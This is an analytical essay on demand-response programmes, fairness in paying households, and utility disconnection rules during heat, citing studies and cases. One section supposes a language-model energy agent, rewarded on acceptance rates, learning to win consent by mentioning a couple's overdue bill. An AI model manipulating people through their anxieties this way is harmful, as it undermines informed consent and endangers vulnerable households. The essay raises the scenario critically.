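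Wu and colleagues simulated five households in Tianjin and Berlin, each with three to five members, and one-hour events from 18:00 to 19:00. A language model played the members, who differed in their routines and their attitudes to comfort, price and automation. Their own agent remembers each household's preferences and past decisions, picks among plans from conventional controllers and writes a personal explanation. They compared it with another language-model assistant, called HEMA, and three conventional controllers. In the capacity test, each method made 70 requests:

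| Method | Requests accepted | Accepted requests delivered within 20% of the promise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyBridge agent | 71.4% | 90.0% | 64.3% |
| HEMA assistant | 37.1% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| Model predictive control | 27.1% | 63.2% | 17.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.3% | 70.6% | 17.1% |
| Fixed rules with an optimised schedule | 22.9% | 93.8% | 21.4% |

Some of the comparison methods were weak. The cooling rule in the last row could switch off the air conditioner during an event and had no term for indoor temperature, so it is not surprising that most simulated residents refused.

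Real people responded similarly to the simulated ones. Wu and colleagues asked 584 people to play assigned household roles and judge three of the methods. They accepted 72.1% of proposals from the EnergyBridge agent, 45.2% from HEMA and 25.7% from model predictive control. But the participants were aged 20 to 55, with an average age of 32, and they judged an imaginary home that they didn't have to live in or pay bills for. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how a poor couple in their seventies would respond, or whether they should accept the proposals.

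### The trouble with scoring an agent on acceptance

One experiment in the benchmark gives reason for concern about rewarding an agent when households accept its proposals. Wu and colleagues kept the event, the household and the physical plan the same and removed parts of what the agent knew or wrote. With everything in place, the simulated households accepted 77.1% of the proposals. The rate fell to 45.7% without the household's profile, and to 37.1% when a generic explanation replaced the personal one. Room temperatures would have been the same in each case, so about half of the acceptance depended on the wording.

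A carer may accept a proposal because the plan suits her, for example when a message tells her that the water will be hot before bath time. In the study with human players, people in the carer's role accepted the EnergyBridge agent's proposals most often, at 80.2%, compared with 42.9% for HEMA's. But a message can also win consent by mentioning whatever the household is most anxious about. Both kinds of consent raise the acceptance rate equally, so scoring an agent on that rate does not reward honest messages over ones that play on anxiety.

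The agent can drift in this direction without any special training. The EnergyBridge agent stores earlier proposals and the household's decisions and feedback, and uses them to write the next proposal. Suppose the couple refuse twice, then accept when the message mentions their overdue bill. An agent built to improve acceptance will mention the bill again. Every message may be true, but by August the couple may be agreeing to events out of fear about the bill.

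Averaging makes this worse, because the simulation sets the household's chance of accepting to the mean of its members' chances. If three people are 90% likely to agree and a grandmother with heart disease is 10% likely, the household's chance is 70%. A refusal from anyone the heat could injure should be enough for the household to decline.

Acceptance is still worth measuring because an aggregator needs to know how much demand reduction it can rely on, but the agent should not try to maximise acceptance. A better objective would limit the agent to plans that stay within the health limit, fix the factual content of every request and prevent the agent from using information about debts when it writes one. Developers could also test the agent with deliberately bad plans. If households agree to an event that reaches 29 °C nearly as often as to one that stops at 26 °C, the agent's explanations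 are not helping them judge the plans.

### When the payment is the pressure

Money can do the same work as wording. Pashaki, Maleki and Badiee (2026), in *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning*, trained software to set hourly payments for reductions, using data from three households. Their model of the company's profit is

profit = (wholesale price − payment rate) × reduction

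and their model of each household's benefit is

benefit = ρ × payment − (1 − ρ) × discomfort

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the household cares about money compared with comfort. They describe households with a high ρ as more responsive to incentives. In practice, a high ρ could mean that the household is broke.

Suppose the couple and their richer neighbours would dislike losing 1 kWh of cooling equally, but ρ is 0.8 for the couple and 0.5 for the neighbours. If the neighbours want at least 60 cents to give it up, the couple will accept 15 cents. At a wholesale price of $1 per kWh, the company can make up to 85 cents from the couple and 40 cents from the neighbours. Software that learns to maximise this profit and can offer each household a different rate would learn to call on the couple first and pay them least. Pashaki and colleagues include lower and upper bounds on the rate,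 and a regulator could set the lower bound so that poor households are not paid less for the same discomfort.

The couple's budget is $14 short in July, which makes demand-response payments tempting. If an aggregator paid $2 for each three-hour shut-off, seven events would cover the shortfall, but the rooms would reach 29.4 °C each time.

Forbidding the sale denies the couple the payment and leaves their bill unchanged, and they can still turn off the air conditioner themselves without being paid. But the aggregator chooses the hottest afternoons, profits from them and can make the offer when the couple are most desperate. It could also use the pre-cooled event instead, which would deliver 2.5 kWh without exceeding the limit. The limit on paid events should therefore stand even when the household would agree to exceed it, and the programme should offer the couple the safer event at a decent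 rate. Households that cannot take part safely need help with the bill from another source.

### What valid consent needs

A valid agreement starts with facts that the household can use. "We may briefly adjust your thermostat" is not enough for someone to picture the afternoon. A request to the couple could read: "The grid will be short of power from 4 to 7 today. We would cool your home to 23 °C first and then let it warm to 26 °C at most. You would earn about 35 cents, and your bill would fall by about the same. If you say no, nothing else changes." (The payment assumes the Chinese trial's rate.)

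Refusing a demand-response event has to be as easy as accepting it, and should not lead to removal from the programme, a worse tariff or repeated requests the same day. The override has to work on the thermostat itself, even when the internet is down, and should end the event for that home at once. People who did not open the account, such as a tenant or a live-in parent, need to be able to use it too.

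Consent can become outdated because a resident may fall ill, a baby may arrive, or the person who accepted the terms may move away. The Texas Administrative Code's *Goal for Average Total Residential Load Reduction* makes participation expire when the electricity contract ends or the customer changes supplier. It also requires that programmes not adversely affect the needs of registered critical-care and chronic-condition customers. Renewing consent annually, with a short question about who lives in the home, would catch more changes than letting it expire with the contract.

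People tire of being messaged before every event, even if asking each time seems the most respectful approach. When Bourg and colleagues changed settings hour by hour, residents received up to seven notifications per event, and no thermostat completed every command on any test day. A reasonable compromise is to treat a clear yes at enrolment as permission for events that stay within the health limit, with one notice beforehand and a working override. The health limit makes this tolerable, because a resident who misses the notice comes to little harm. If a household has never said yes, silence should mean no, as it did in the Chinese trial.

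A true emergency is the hardest case, because a blackout would turn off the couple's cooling as well. A utility may have good reason to keep healthy people's homes a few degrees warmer for an hour or two, if the enrolment terms plainly said it could. It has much less reason to lock the thermostats of people whom the heat could kill. Anderson and colleagues estimate that automated programmes supplied less than a tenth of the reduction in demand during California's 2022 emergency, so exempting the frailest enrolled households would have made very little difference to the grid.

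## Sharing reductions and payments between households

An aggregator that limits frail households' reductions to protect their health has to get the missing reduction from other homes and decide how to divide the payments. If its software only minimises cost, it will choose the homes that offer reductions at the lowest price. A home may accept a low price because it has good equipment or because it is short of money.

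### Buying from the cheapest homes

The aggregator has promised the grid a certain reduction and wants to pay as little as possible for it:

minimise the sum of (payment rate × reduction) over all homes, with the reductions adding up to the target

The software ranks the homes by the price at which they would sell, then buys from the cheapest upwards until it reaches the target.

Homes with batteries or electric cars usually rank among those that can reduce demand with the least burden. Using a battery causes some wear and loses a little energy, but it doesn't make the home hot. Richer households own more of this equipment, so they get more of the payments. Tesla, for example, pays owners of its home batteries $2 to $5 per kWh.

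Poorer households often have smaller reductions to sell, and the aggregator may not credit them in full. *Implementing Load Flexibility Programs To Help Alleviate Low-Income Energy Burden*, by Farabaugh of the energy software company Uplight, compares two homes with 3 kW air conditioners. During an event, the leaky home cuts its average use from 1.8 to 1.08 kW, and the typical home from 1.2 to 0.24 kW. If the aggregator uses the typical home's 1.2 kW as everyone's baseline, the leaky home seems to have saved only 0.12 kW, a sixth of its real reduction. Farabaugh assumed these figures, but the Michigan utility Consumers Energy found a similar gap between the two groups' reductions, with low-income participants delivering 60% to 75% as much as other customers.

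The ranking can also cut poor households' energy use first. In the previous section, the couple would give up 1 kWh of cooling for 15 cents, while their richer neighbours wanted 60 cents for the same discomfort. If using a battery costs its owner 20 cents per kWh, the software would turn off the couple's air conditioner before it used the battery.

Survey evidence on who would accept reductions, and for how much, is mixed. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of social–Psychological factors and financial incentives in demand response*, asked 826 Americans what bill reduction they would want for a warmer home. Older people and those with a greater need for comfort asked for more, which gives them some protection. When the home was empty, 43% of the people who would raise the thermostat setting for nothing had low incomes, compared with 25% of those who refused at any price. When somebody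 was at home, income made no clear difference. Those who refused at any price mostly cited medical needs, and some said their thermostat was already as high as they could bear.

Past electricity use is also a poor guide to need. JPMorganChase found that low-income households in Houston spent an extra $0.63 on air conditioning per cooling degree day, a standard measure of hot weather, while high-income households spent an extra $0.90. PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) similarly criticizes the usual estimates of what a power cut costs, because they often rely on income, property values and willingness to pay, and so count the same loss for less in a poor home.

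### A pricing game with three kinds of fairness

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants*, worked out what happens when a regulator requires the aggregator to treat homes more equally. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The aggregator offers each home a price, and the home chooses how much energy to sell:

gain = price × energy sold − cost

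cost = ½ × a × energy² + (b − a × capacity) × energy

Capacity is the most a home can supply, and a and b are constants that are the same for all homes. Each extra unit costs a home more than the last, but homes with a large capacity start from a lower cost. The aggregator resells the energy at the wholesale price, up to a limit set by the grid.

The paper considers three fairness criteria. Under energy fairness, every home supplies the same share of its capacity. Under price fairness, every home gets the same price per unit, and under utility fairness, every home ends up with the same gain. A number α sets how strictly the aggregator applies a criterion. At 0 the aggregator only maximises profit, and at 1 it removes the gap between homes completely.

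The first theorem shows that an aggregator interested only in profit always buys more from the home with the larger capacity. When the grid's limit binds, a larger difference in capacity usually raises the homes' total gain but divides it less equally.

The second theorem shows that all three criteria can be satisfied at once only when the price is so low that nobody sells anything, which leaves the aggregator with no profit. At any single price high enough to attract a seller, the more flexible home sells more and gains more.

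Price fairness requires the aggregator to pay every home the same price per unit, and it never helps the less flexible home. In one of the paper's examples, the homes have capacities of 1 and 8 units, the wholesale price is 12, a = 1 and b = 9. Without this rule, the aggregator pays the small home 9 per unit and the large one 6.5, because the small home is harder to persuade. If it has to offer one price, 6.5 is the most profitable. The small home sells nothing below 8, so it drops out and loses the little it had gained.

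Energy fairness can increase the homes' total gain, distribute that gain more evenly and raise social welfare (the homes' gains plus the aggregator's profit), but only at moderate levels of α. Even then, the less flexible home supplies its whole capacity and gets no extra benefit. Utility fairness never harms the less flexible home, but it never benefits the more flexible one or raises social welfare.

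### The Norwegian test

Chen, Kim and colleagues applied the model to 1,233 households from iFlex, an experiment in which the Norwegian grid operator Statnett charged very high prices on selected days in the winter of 2020–21. They sorted the households into three groups by normal electricity use between noon and 1 p.m. The high-use group had a larger share of high-income households. The aggregator had to collect 80% of everyone's normal use.

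The percentages in the table are the paper's results when each criterion is fully enforced. The gains per home are for one hour, in øre (about a tenth of a US cent), and come from solving the model with the paper's published constants.

| Rule | Low-use home | Middle home | High-use home | Total consumer gain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1.7 | 10.3 | 23.5 | | |
| Energy fairness | 1.1 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +11.91% | −0.69% |
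| Price fairness | 0.4 | 10.0 | 41.5 | +29.42% | −2.32% |
| Utility fairness | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 | +50.47% | −6.45% |

Price fairness raises the total gain by almost a third but takes away about three-quarters of what the low-use homes had. Energy fairness also moves money towards the high-use homes. Only utility fairness helps the low-use homes, but it reduces social welfare by 1.06%, while the other two criteria raise it by 0.50% and 0.68%.

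When the target was only 30% of normal use, the profit-maximising aggregator bought nothing from the low-use homes, even under price fairness. It did buy from them under energy fairness and utility fairness, but total consumer gain and social welfare were lower.

The average household gained only about 9 øre, or one US cent, so the 50.47% increase is worth half a cent. Households in the model also respond implausibly strongly to price. With the estimated constants, a high-use home sells nothing at 4.36 kroner per kWh and its entire electricity use at 4.57 kroner. By comparison, participants in the Chinese trial described earlier cut their use by 7.3%.

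A more serious problem for sick people is that the study assumes a home can cut all of its normal electricity use. In the profit-only solution, the low-use homes therefore switch off everything for an hour, including any medical equipment. A household that runs an air conditioner and an oxygen concentrator all afternoon would count as very flexible.

### Two homes and three rules

Suppose the couple's neighbours, who have the same kind of house, own a 10 kWh battery and keep a fifth of it in reserve. The aggregator needs 8 kWh from the two homes over three hours when it is 42 °C outside. The aggregator receives $1 per kWh from the grid and passes on half, $4 in total, to the households. Under the first two rules, it pays both households 50 cents per kWh.

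The table values battery use at 20 cents per kWh and the couple's lost cooling at 60 cents, which is what they would ask to be paid if they had their neighbours' income.

| Rule | Couple supply | Neighbours supply | Couple's warmest room | Couple's gain | Neighbours' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | 4.25 kWh | 3.75 kWh | 29.4 °C | −$0.42 | $1.13 |
| Equal reductions | 4 kWh | 4 kWh | 29.1 °C | −$0.40 | $1.20 |
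| Equal benefit, payment per kWh | 1 kWh | 7 kWh | 26 °C | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Equal benefit, couple exempt | 0 kWh | 8 kWh | 25 °C | $1.20 | $1.20 |

Under the cheapest-first rule, the aggregator turns off the couple's air conditioner for the whole event because of their asking price of 15 cents. Equal reductions are hardly better. Even if the aggregator pre-cooled the couple's house to 22 °C, it could reduce their use by only about 3.2 kWh before the indoor temperature exceeded the health limit. If one of them had lung disease, the limit would be 25 °C, and without pre-cooling the house could not safely provide any reduction. Equal reductions would then require a sick person to give up cooling while a neighbor's battery was still half full.

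Cutting each household's use by the same fraction of its capacity, which is how the paper defines energy fairness, would still take 2.8 kWh from the couple and warm their rooms to 27.7 °C. If the aggregator counted only what they could give up within the 26 °C limit, their capacity would be 1.1 kWh and their share of the cut about 0.9 kWh. The definition of capacity therefore needs to include the health limit.

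Equalising benefits works only if the software values discomfort properly. At the couple's own price of 15 cents, they seem to gain $1.49 from the cheapest-first rule, more than they would from being exempt. Software that used this price to equalise benefits would also switch off their cooling for three hours and record a gain of $1.31 for each household. Income weighting could correct the price, but the health limit is the safer protection.

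### Spreading the requests over a season

An aggregator may have a commercial reason to share requests more widely, because households that are never called may leave. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, modelled this by assuming that a household becomes more available each time it takes part, but by a smaller amount each time. Under that assumption, shifting some requests from the households called most often to the others increases what the pool can supply later.

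In a simulation of 257 Norwegian households over 225 events, moderately equalising the reductions households supplied raised long-run profit, but strongly equalising them lowered it by making too little use of the cheapest homes. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when every home supplies the same amount to nearly 1 when one home supplies everything. Near-equal sharing reduced the index from 0.36–0.38 to about 0.25.

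Strict equality can also waste capacity. If the couple can supply only 1 kWh, the neighbours are limited to 1 kWh too, and the grid gets 2 kWh instead of 8. Chen and Xu avoid this by requiring the same total reduction as before and relaxing the equality rule just enough to deliver it. Their version always earned at least as much profit as strict equality and left the Gini index almost unchanged.

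The case for fairness as an investment depends on whether taking part makes people more available later. In the Norwegian data, households with a stronger record of responding cut their use more in later events, but they may have been keener all along. When Chen and Xu weakened the effect of taking part on availability in the model, the extra profit from fairness shrank or disappeared. They also multiplied wholesale prices by about 40 so that the households would take part.

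In *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (2021), Mareček, Roubalík and colleagues propose that a home's long-run average payment should not depend on conditions at the start. They prove that many traditional controllers cannot guarantee this. Without this guarantee, a household that joined during a heatwave and refused its first few requests could keep getting fewer paid events than an identical home that joined in spring.

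### Raising the position of the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls argued that social arrangements should benefit the least advantaged. Li, Mount and Tong (2024), in *Decentralized Equitable Energy Access in Energy Communities*, apply this idea to a group of households that share solar power through a non-profit operator. The operator maximises the members' total benefit but must keep the worst-off member's benefit from electricity above a set minimum. Everyone pays the same price per kWh, and a fixed charge that differs between households moves money to those with less. No household may end up worse off than it would be on the utility's ordinary tariff.

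The money for payments comes from trading electricity within the group. In their simulation of 100 homes, 75 with solar panels, the utility sells electricity at 40 cents per kWh and buys it back at 20 cents. Each kWh that one member's panels supply to another member therefore saves the group 20 cents, which the operator can share out. Members with small energy budgets gained the most, without having to cut their energy use.

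The scheme uses electricity consumption, on the same scale for everyone, to determine which households are worst off. A couple in a leaky house could be counted as well served because they use plenty of electricity, even if they are too hot. A better measure would need information about the home and the people in it. *Fairness of Energy Distribution Mechanisms in Collective Self-Consumption Schemes* (2025) compares several definitions of fairness for shared solar power but omits the one based on need, because data on income and vulnerability are often unavailable.

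Jadhav and More (2026), in *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, used a language model to set policy for simulated households in Budapest that trade electricity with one another on a winter day. Every six hours, the model reads a summary of the group's energy burdens and sets upper and lower price limits, a carbon allowance and a subsidy for low-income homes. Separate software does the trading, and another program blocks trades that would overload the local grid.

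| Policy | Gini index of energy burden | Average energy burden | Total bill per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.351 | 24.7% | €148.00 |
| Fixed rule | 0.330 | 21.7% | €135.70 |
| Language-model agent | 0.305 | 17.7% | €120.30 |

The agent's advantage over the fixed rule on the Gini index was not statistically robust. Jadhav and More also acknowledge that nobody in the simulation pays for the subsidy. The subsidy's size alone explained 98.5% of the variation in the Gini index across their test conditions, so the agent succeeded mainly by choosing that size well. A very small model kept 92% of the improvement, which suggests the task needs little reasoning. Like any measure based on energy burden, the index would also improve if poor households turned off their heating.

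*Scalable Fairness Shaping* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model differently, to score the fairness of trades while the trading software is learning. In either design, somebody still has to decide how much money to transfer and who provides it.

### Who pays for protection

Protecting the couple can be cheap, but the cost depends mostly on who else is in the pool. If the aggregator paid each home its asking price, replacing the couple's 4.25 kWh with energy from the neighbours' battery would cost 21 cents more per event. Without the battery, the aggregator would have to pay better-off households 60 cents per kWh to use less cooling, which would cost $1.91 more per event.

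If the aggregator has to bear this cost, it has a reason to avoid enrolling poor households, which a quota can counter. According to Chen, Kim and colleagues, the Californian utility PG&E requires at least 60% of participants in one programme to come from disadvantaged or low-income communities. The programme uses home batteries and smart electrical panels (PG&E, 2025), so people may not have to give up cooling to take part. Recruiting can be expensive, though. Farabaugh reports that a low-income thermostat pilot in Mississippi spent $83,444 in 2022, when it had 19 participants, after the pandemic and a hurricane disrupted enrolment.

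Other participants can pay instead. In the two-home example, the neighbours gain $1.20 if they share the payment with the exempt couple and $2.40 if they keep it all. A rival aggregator could offer the neighbours more, and if they switched, the couple would lose their share. *Cost versus Resilience in Energy Communities* (2025) found in a simulation that subsidising two energy-poor members affected every other group in the community. Such a transfer is more stable if the regulator imposes it on all aggregators or the utility pays it from rates.

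The utility may be able to afford the couple's credit. Chen, Kim and colleagues cite a US government estimate that virtual power plants cost $43 per kW a year, 56.6% less than gas plants built for peak demand. That implies a saving of about $56 per kW, or $150 a year for the 2.7 kW that the two homes supply together. Some of that saving could fund the credit, which at $1.20 for each of ten events would total $12 a summer, nearly enough to cover the couple's $14 shortfall in July.

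Outside companies may also contribute money. Power Magazine's *PG&E, Google, Rewiring America Launch VPP in California* describes a programme announced in September 2026, and Latitude Media reports that Google is funding it. PG&E told Latitude Media that it aims for the programme to put downward pressure on rates but does not yet know whether it will. Lower rates would help people who never take part, including those too ill to do so, but each would probably save only a small amount.

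A direct credit would help the couple more. The credit should not depend on the energy they supply, because any payment per kWh gives people who need cooling a reason to go without it. Some healthy people might claim to be frail, but $12 a summer is a weak incentive to lie, and battery owners could still earn more by selling. *Distributionally Fair Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading* (2025) suggests another source of money, a non-profit community solar plant that trades to make the results fairer for energy-poor households.

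A utility could also put a battery in the couple's home so they could earn payments without getting hot. Some companies already install batteries at no upfront cost and recover the money from demand-response revenue. However, the usual reserve may be too small for a household with medical equipment. A 20% reserve in a 10 kWh battery would run the oxygen concentrator described earlier for less than six hours.

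## Debt scoring and disconnection by utilities

A credit or a free battery helps the couple only while their home has power. Whether it stays connected depends on the utility's debt software, which uses the account balance and normally has no information about the indoor temperature. The software records their $14 shortfall in July like any other unpaid debt.

### From a missed payment to a disconnection

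Most American utilities follow similar steps. When a customer misses the due date, the billing software adds a late fee and sends reminders, and the utility may offer a payment plan. If the debt remains, the utility sends a final disconnection notice. On the disconnection date, a worker visits the home to shut off the supply or, if the home has a smart meter, the software does so remotely. To restore service, the customer pays some or all of the debt or joins a payment plan.

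Stephanie Pullman, a 72-year-old who lived alone near Phoenix on less than $1,000 a month, went through these steps within weeks. *On 107-degree day, APS cut power to Stephanie Pullman’s home* (Whitman, 2019) reports that Arizona Public Service (APS) mailed her a warning on 23 August 2018 that gave her five days to pay $176.84. According to the Observer-Reporter's *An Arizona woman died after her power was cut*, APS received $125 towards the bill, then disconnected her a few days later over the remaining $51. It was 107 °F (about 42 °C) outside, the same as in the example house. She died at home of heat exposure combined with heart disease.

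One customer's account showed that 71% of the bill had just been paid. A rule that checks only for a past-due balance would treat her like someone who had paid nothing.

In Britain, a supplier may install a prepayment meter instead of disconnecting a household in debt, and recover the debt by keeping part of each top-up. When the credit runs out, the power stops. This is called self-disconnection, and it is not included in disconnection counts because the supplier did not cut the power.

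In February 2023, The Times reported that agents working for British Gas had broken into vulnerable people's homes to fit prepayment meters. Suppliers stopped forced installations at the request of Ofgem, the energy regulator. Ofgem later let them resume under stricter rules, which protect homes with a child under two, people who need a constant supply for their health, and people aged 75 or over without support.

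Little is known about which prepaid households suffer most. An ESCoE presentation (2025) describes plans to match household surveys with smart-meter data to see which households lose supply most often and whether existing hardship measures identify them.

### What the scoring models do

Some utilities use a propensity-to-pay model, which scores how likely each customer is to pay based on past records. The utility can use the scores to decide whom to contact, whether to send a friendly reminder or a final notice, and which homes to disconnect first.

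Evidence about debt-scoring models comes mostly from companies and trade groups that promote them. The Utility Analytics Institute's *Reducing bad debt collections costs with predictive analytics* (2019) claims that most utilities already have enough payment history to build one. It recommends scoring all customers, whatever their past behaviour, possibly with data from outside the utility. The consultancy E Source (2024) advised utilities to group customers by risk score and age when planning collections.

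California's utilities described a simpler method to the state regulator, the CPUC. They disconnect the customers with the oldest debts first.

If the goal is to maximise the debt recovered, the value of threatening a customer is

gain = debt × (chance of payment with the threat − chance without it) − cost of the threat

Suppose the couple and their richer neighbours each owe $150. The neighbours forgot the bill while on holiday. A threat would raise their chance of paying from 70% to 95%, which adds about $37 to the expected payment. The same threat would raise the couple's chance from 30% to 80%, because they would skip a prescription or switch off the air conditioner to find the money. That adds $75, so the software would threaten the couple first.

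If a household pays after a disconnection threat, the utility records a success, and the next version of its debt-scoring model learns that threats work well on similar households. If the household also cuts back on cooling, its next bill will be smaller, which makes the account look even healthier.

Many households go without essentials to pay for electricity. Clean Energy Transition Institute's *Disconnected* cites a September 2026 survey in which one in five Americans reported cutting back on groceries to afford electricity. In Australia, RMIT University's *New research outlines alternatives to harmful electricity disconnections* (2025) describes households that went short of food and medicine to keep the power on. Justice and Equity Centre's *Powerless* (2024) treats this as hidden payment difficulty and also found people borrowing to pay their bills, which may leave them with a perfect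 payment record.

### Cannot pay or will not pay

Payment records alone cannot show whether a customer is unable or unwilling to pay. In 2025 the CPUC considered, as a new law required, whether utilities should take account of a customer's ability to pay. Consumer groups defined ability to pay as being able to pay in full and on time without giving up essentials, and wanted utilities to assess it by talking to customers. Most of the utilities replied that this would require a lot of sensitive information that they could not always obtain or verify. Southwest Gas said the only relevant information it collected was payment history and enrolment in assistance programmes.

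The commission told utilities to use eligibility for two discount programmes as a stand-in for inability to pay, but did not require them to change their disconnection practices as a result. One consumer group objected that many people in difficulty never enrol in these programmes.

A customer's failure to respond is also a poor sign that they are unwilling to pay. E Source's *Utilities are underestimating the financial risk of affordability* notes that customers in debt may avoid contact because they fear collections or disconnection. In New Jersey, PSE&G cut off power to Linda Daniels, a 68-year-old who depended on oxygen, during a heatwave in July 2018. The company told Fortune (2018) that it had tried to notify her at least 15 times since January and had no record of her condition. Her son said there had been no shut-off notice. A model trained on contact attempts would probably have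 scored her as unresponsive, but the utility needed someone to find out why she wasn't responding.

### Who loses supply

The EIA counted 13.4 million electricity disconnections in 2024, with a monthly high of 1.5 million in October and a low of about 967,000 in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the October peak to state bans on disconnections.

Utilities made 11.4 million reconnections that year, about 85 for every 100 disconnections. The survey did not record how long homes went without power or how many accounts lost it more than once. Some households not reconnected that year may have regained power in 2025, moved out or stayed without it.

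California's three large private utilities disconnected customers more than 422,000 times in 2025, about a third more than in 2024, according to TURN's *California Strengthens Protections Against Disconnections During Extreme Heat*. TURN is a consumer group that campaigns for tighter rules.

*Assessing demographic vulnerability and weather impacts on utility disconnections in California* (2024), by Trevor Memmott and colleagues, used ZIP-code data from four large utilities. It found higher disconnection rates in areas with more Black and Hispanic households, and in areas with more young children, even after controlling for income, housing and energy costs. *The Incidence of Extreme Economic Stress* (Cicala, 2021) found that Illinois customers in Black and Hispanic ZIP codes were about four times as likely to be disconnected in 2018–2019. They were also two to three times as likely to be on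 deferred payment plans, which suggests that many of them had been trying to pay.

Both studies compare areas, so they cannot show how a utility treated individual households. They show why leaving race out of a scoring model is not enough, since a model that includes the ZIP code can reproduce the same pattern. A model that uses past disconnections can also reproduce it, because households that lose power once tend to lose it again, as Sanya Carley said in Resources for the Future's *Energy Poverty and Utility Disconnections in the United States, with Sanya Carley*.

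The harm can continue after the debt is written off or the power is restored. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a family in temporary housing who owed $1,035 for electricity and found that many rental listings excluded anyone with such a debt. In LAist's *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state*, a lawyer for a consumer group says that living without electricity can lead to eviction or the loss of child custody.

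Most states banned disconnections during the Covid pandemic, which provides some evidence of what such bans do. Energy Equity Project's *From Fame to Shame….And Back Again* (2026) cites a study that compared places with and without bans during the first eight months. It estimated that a complete national ban on energy and water shut-offs would have reduced deaths by 14.8%. But places with bans probably took other precautions too. Any benefit also likely came from things like handwashing and staying at home, which matter much more in a pandemic than in an ordinary summer.

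### Rules the software must follow

Regulators limit disconnections with rules that software can check before it cuts off a household's supply. The rules differ in the information they require and in which households they fail to protect.

| Rule | Example | Information needed | Who can be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | California: none if 90 °F (32 °C) is forecast within 72 hours | Local forecast | Homes already disconnected |
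| Date | Arizona: none from 1 June to 15 October | Calendar | People in hot weather outside those dates |
| Medical status | Oregon: delay for as long as the illness is expected to last | Medical certificate | Anyone who has not filed one |
| Size of debt | Much of Australia: none below A$500 | Account balance | People with large debts |

A date rule is the easiest to follow and apply correctly. After Pullman's death, Arizona let utilities choose between banning disconnections on the dates in the table and banning them on days forecast to be above 95 °F (35 °C) or below freezing. APS chose the dates, so its customers know in advance when they cannot be disconnected, and a wrong forecast cannot remove that protection.

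But the debt keeps growing during the ban. The couple would owe $56 by mid-October, slightly more than Pullman did, and the utility could then disconnect them just as milder weather lets them catch up. Software that waited until late November would probably recover the money without disconnecting anyone.

A temperature rule covers dangerous weather at any time of year, but its protection depends on the threshold and on which companies must follow it. Texas bars electricity retailers from disconnecting customers in a county during a heat advisory and for two days afterward. The rule does not cover city-owned utilities. *What the Data Says About Electricity Shutoffs During Sweltering Texas Summers* (Masum, 2026) found that in July 2024 Georgetown's city-owned utility disconnected two of every 10,000 accounts, while Garland's disconnected 250. Across the state's city-owned utilities, the disconnection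 rate fell 66% from spring to midsummer, but the rate of final notices rose about 10%, so households could still feel threatened.

Medical rules protect the people most at risk only if the utility knows about their condition. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) found that protections for seriously ill people range from strong in some states to little or none in others. When Linda Daniels died, New Jersey law already barred utilities from disconnecting homes with a valid medical emergency. Beach Radio's *New NJ law* reports that an investigation commissioned by PSE&G faulted the company for not restoring her power after relatives had told it about her condition. New Jersey then passed a law named after her that stops utilities from automatically disconnecting customers who need life-sustaining equipment. When software doesn't know a customer's medical status, the safer default is to have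 a person check.

A minimum debt for disconnection would have protected Pullman. The Australian energy regulator raised its minimum from A$300 to A$500 in July 2026 (AER 2025), but the minimum protects only customers who have agreed to repay. California sets another kind of hard limit, a cap on the share of residential customers that a utility may disconnect, and the California Public Utilities Commission proposed extending it. A cap limits total disconnections, but software could meet it by disconnecting only the households least likely to pay.

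### California's heat score

In July 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 4–0 to tighten its temperature rule for disconnections. *Resolution E-5468* (2026) immediately lowered the threshold from 100 °F to 90 °F (38 °C to 32 °C) and gave the utilities six months to switch to CalHeatScore, a state index that rates each ZIP code from 0 to 4 using local records of heat-related emergency visits.

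The utilities wanted to stop disconnections only at Level 3, when these visits are 67% to 100% above normal. The commission chose Level 2, when visits are 33% to 66% above normal. In one sample ZIP code, Level 2 begins when it feels like about 94 °F (34 °C) outside. The utilities argued that the 72-hour forecast already roughly doubles the number of protected days, and that a lower threshold would increase arrears with little health benefit. The commission found that the utilities had offered no data to support Level 3.

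If the score is unavailable, the 90 °F threshold applies, so a broken data feed cannot leave people unprotected. Any software that makes decisions like this needs a similar fallback.

The local score matters because people are less prepared for heat in places that are usually cool. A temperature of 90 °F (32 °C) is ordinary in Fresno, but in Del Norte County, on the northern coast, anything above 76.8 °F (25 °C) counts as extreme heat.

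### Homes disconnected before the heat

The rule does not restore power to homes that were disconnected before a heatwave was forecast. For example, a utility might disconnect a home on Monday, when the three-day forecast stays below 90 °F. If on Tuesday the forecast for Friday rises to 107 °F, the software stops disconnecting other homes, but the first home stays without power through the heatwave unless somebody there pays or agrees to a payment plan.

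In November 2024 consumer groups asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make utilities contact recently disconnected customers before dangerous heat and offer to reconnect them without an upfront payment. Southern California Edison argued that most customers might already be reconnected by the time it found and contacted them. The commission declined the request in 2025, and its 2026 resolution deals only with stopping new disconnections.

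The gap exists because the rule restricts what the utility may do, when it should require that homes have power. "Do not disconnect when dangerous heat is forecast" protects only homes that still have power. "No occupied home may be without power for non-payment when dangerous heat is forecast" would also cover homes disconnected on Monday. Edison says about 98% of reconnections are remote, so most would need only a command to the meter. Staff would still have to check for hazards such as a stove left on, and visit homes whose meters did not respond.

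Self-disconnection creates a similar gap, because prepayment meters cut the supply automatically. Renew Economy's *Inside the fight to stop prepaid disconnections* (2026) reports on an Australian campaign, led by Original Power, to stop automatic disconnections above 40 °C. The meter could instead let the account go into debt until the heat passes.

The European Union's 2024 electricity market reform requires member states to fully protect vulnerable and energy-poor customers from disconnection, either through a ban or equivalent measures. Each country decides who counts as vulnerable, so how well the software protects vulnerable households depends on the national definition. According to RMIT University's *Banning energy disconnections shouldn’t destabilise markets, study finds* (2026), 20 million European households lost electricity or gas in 2022.

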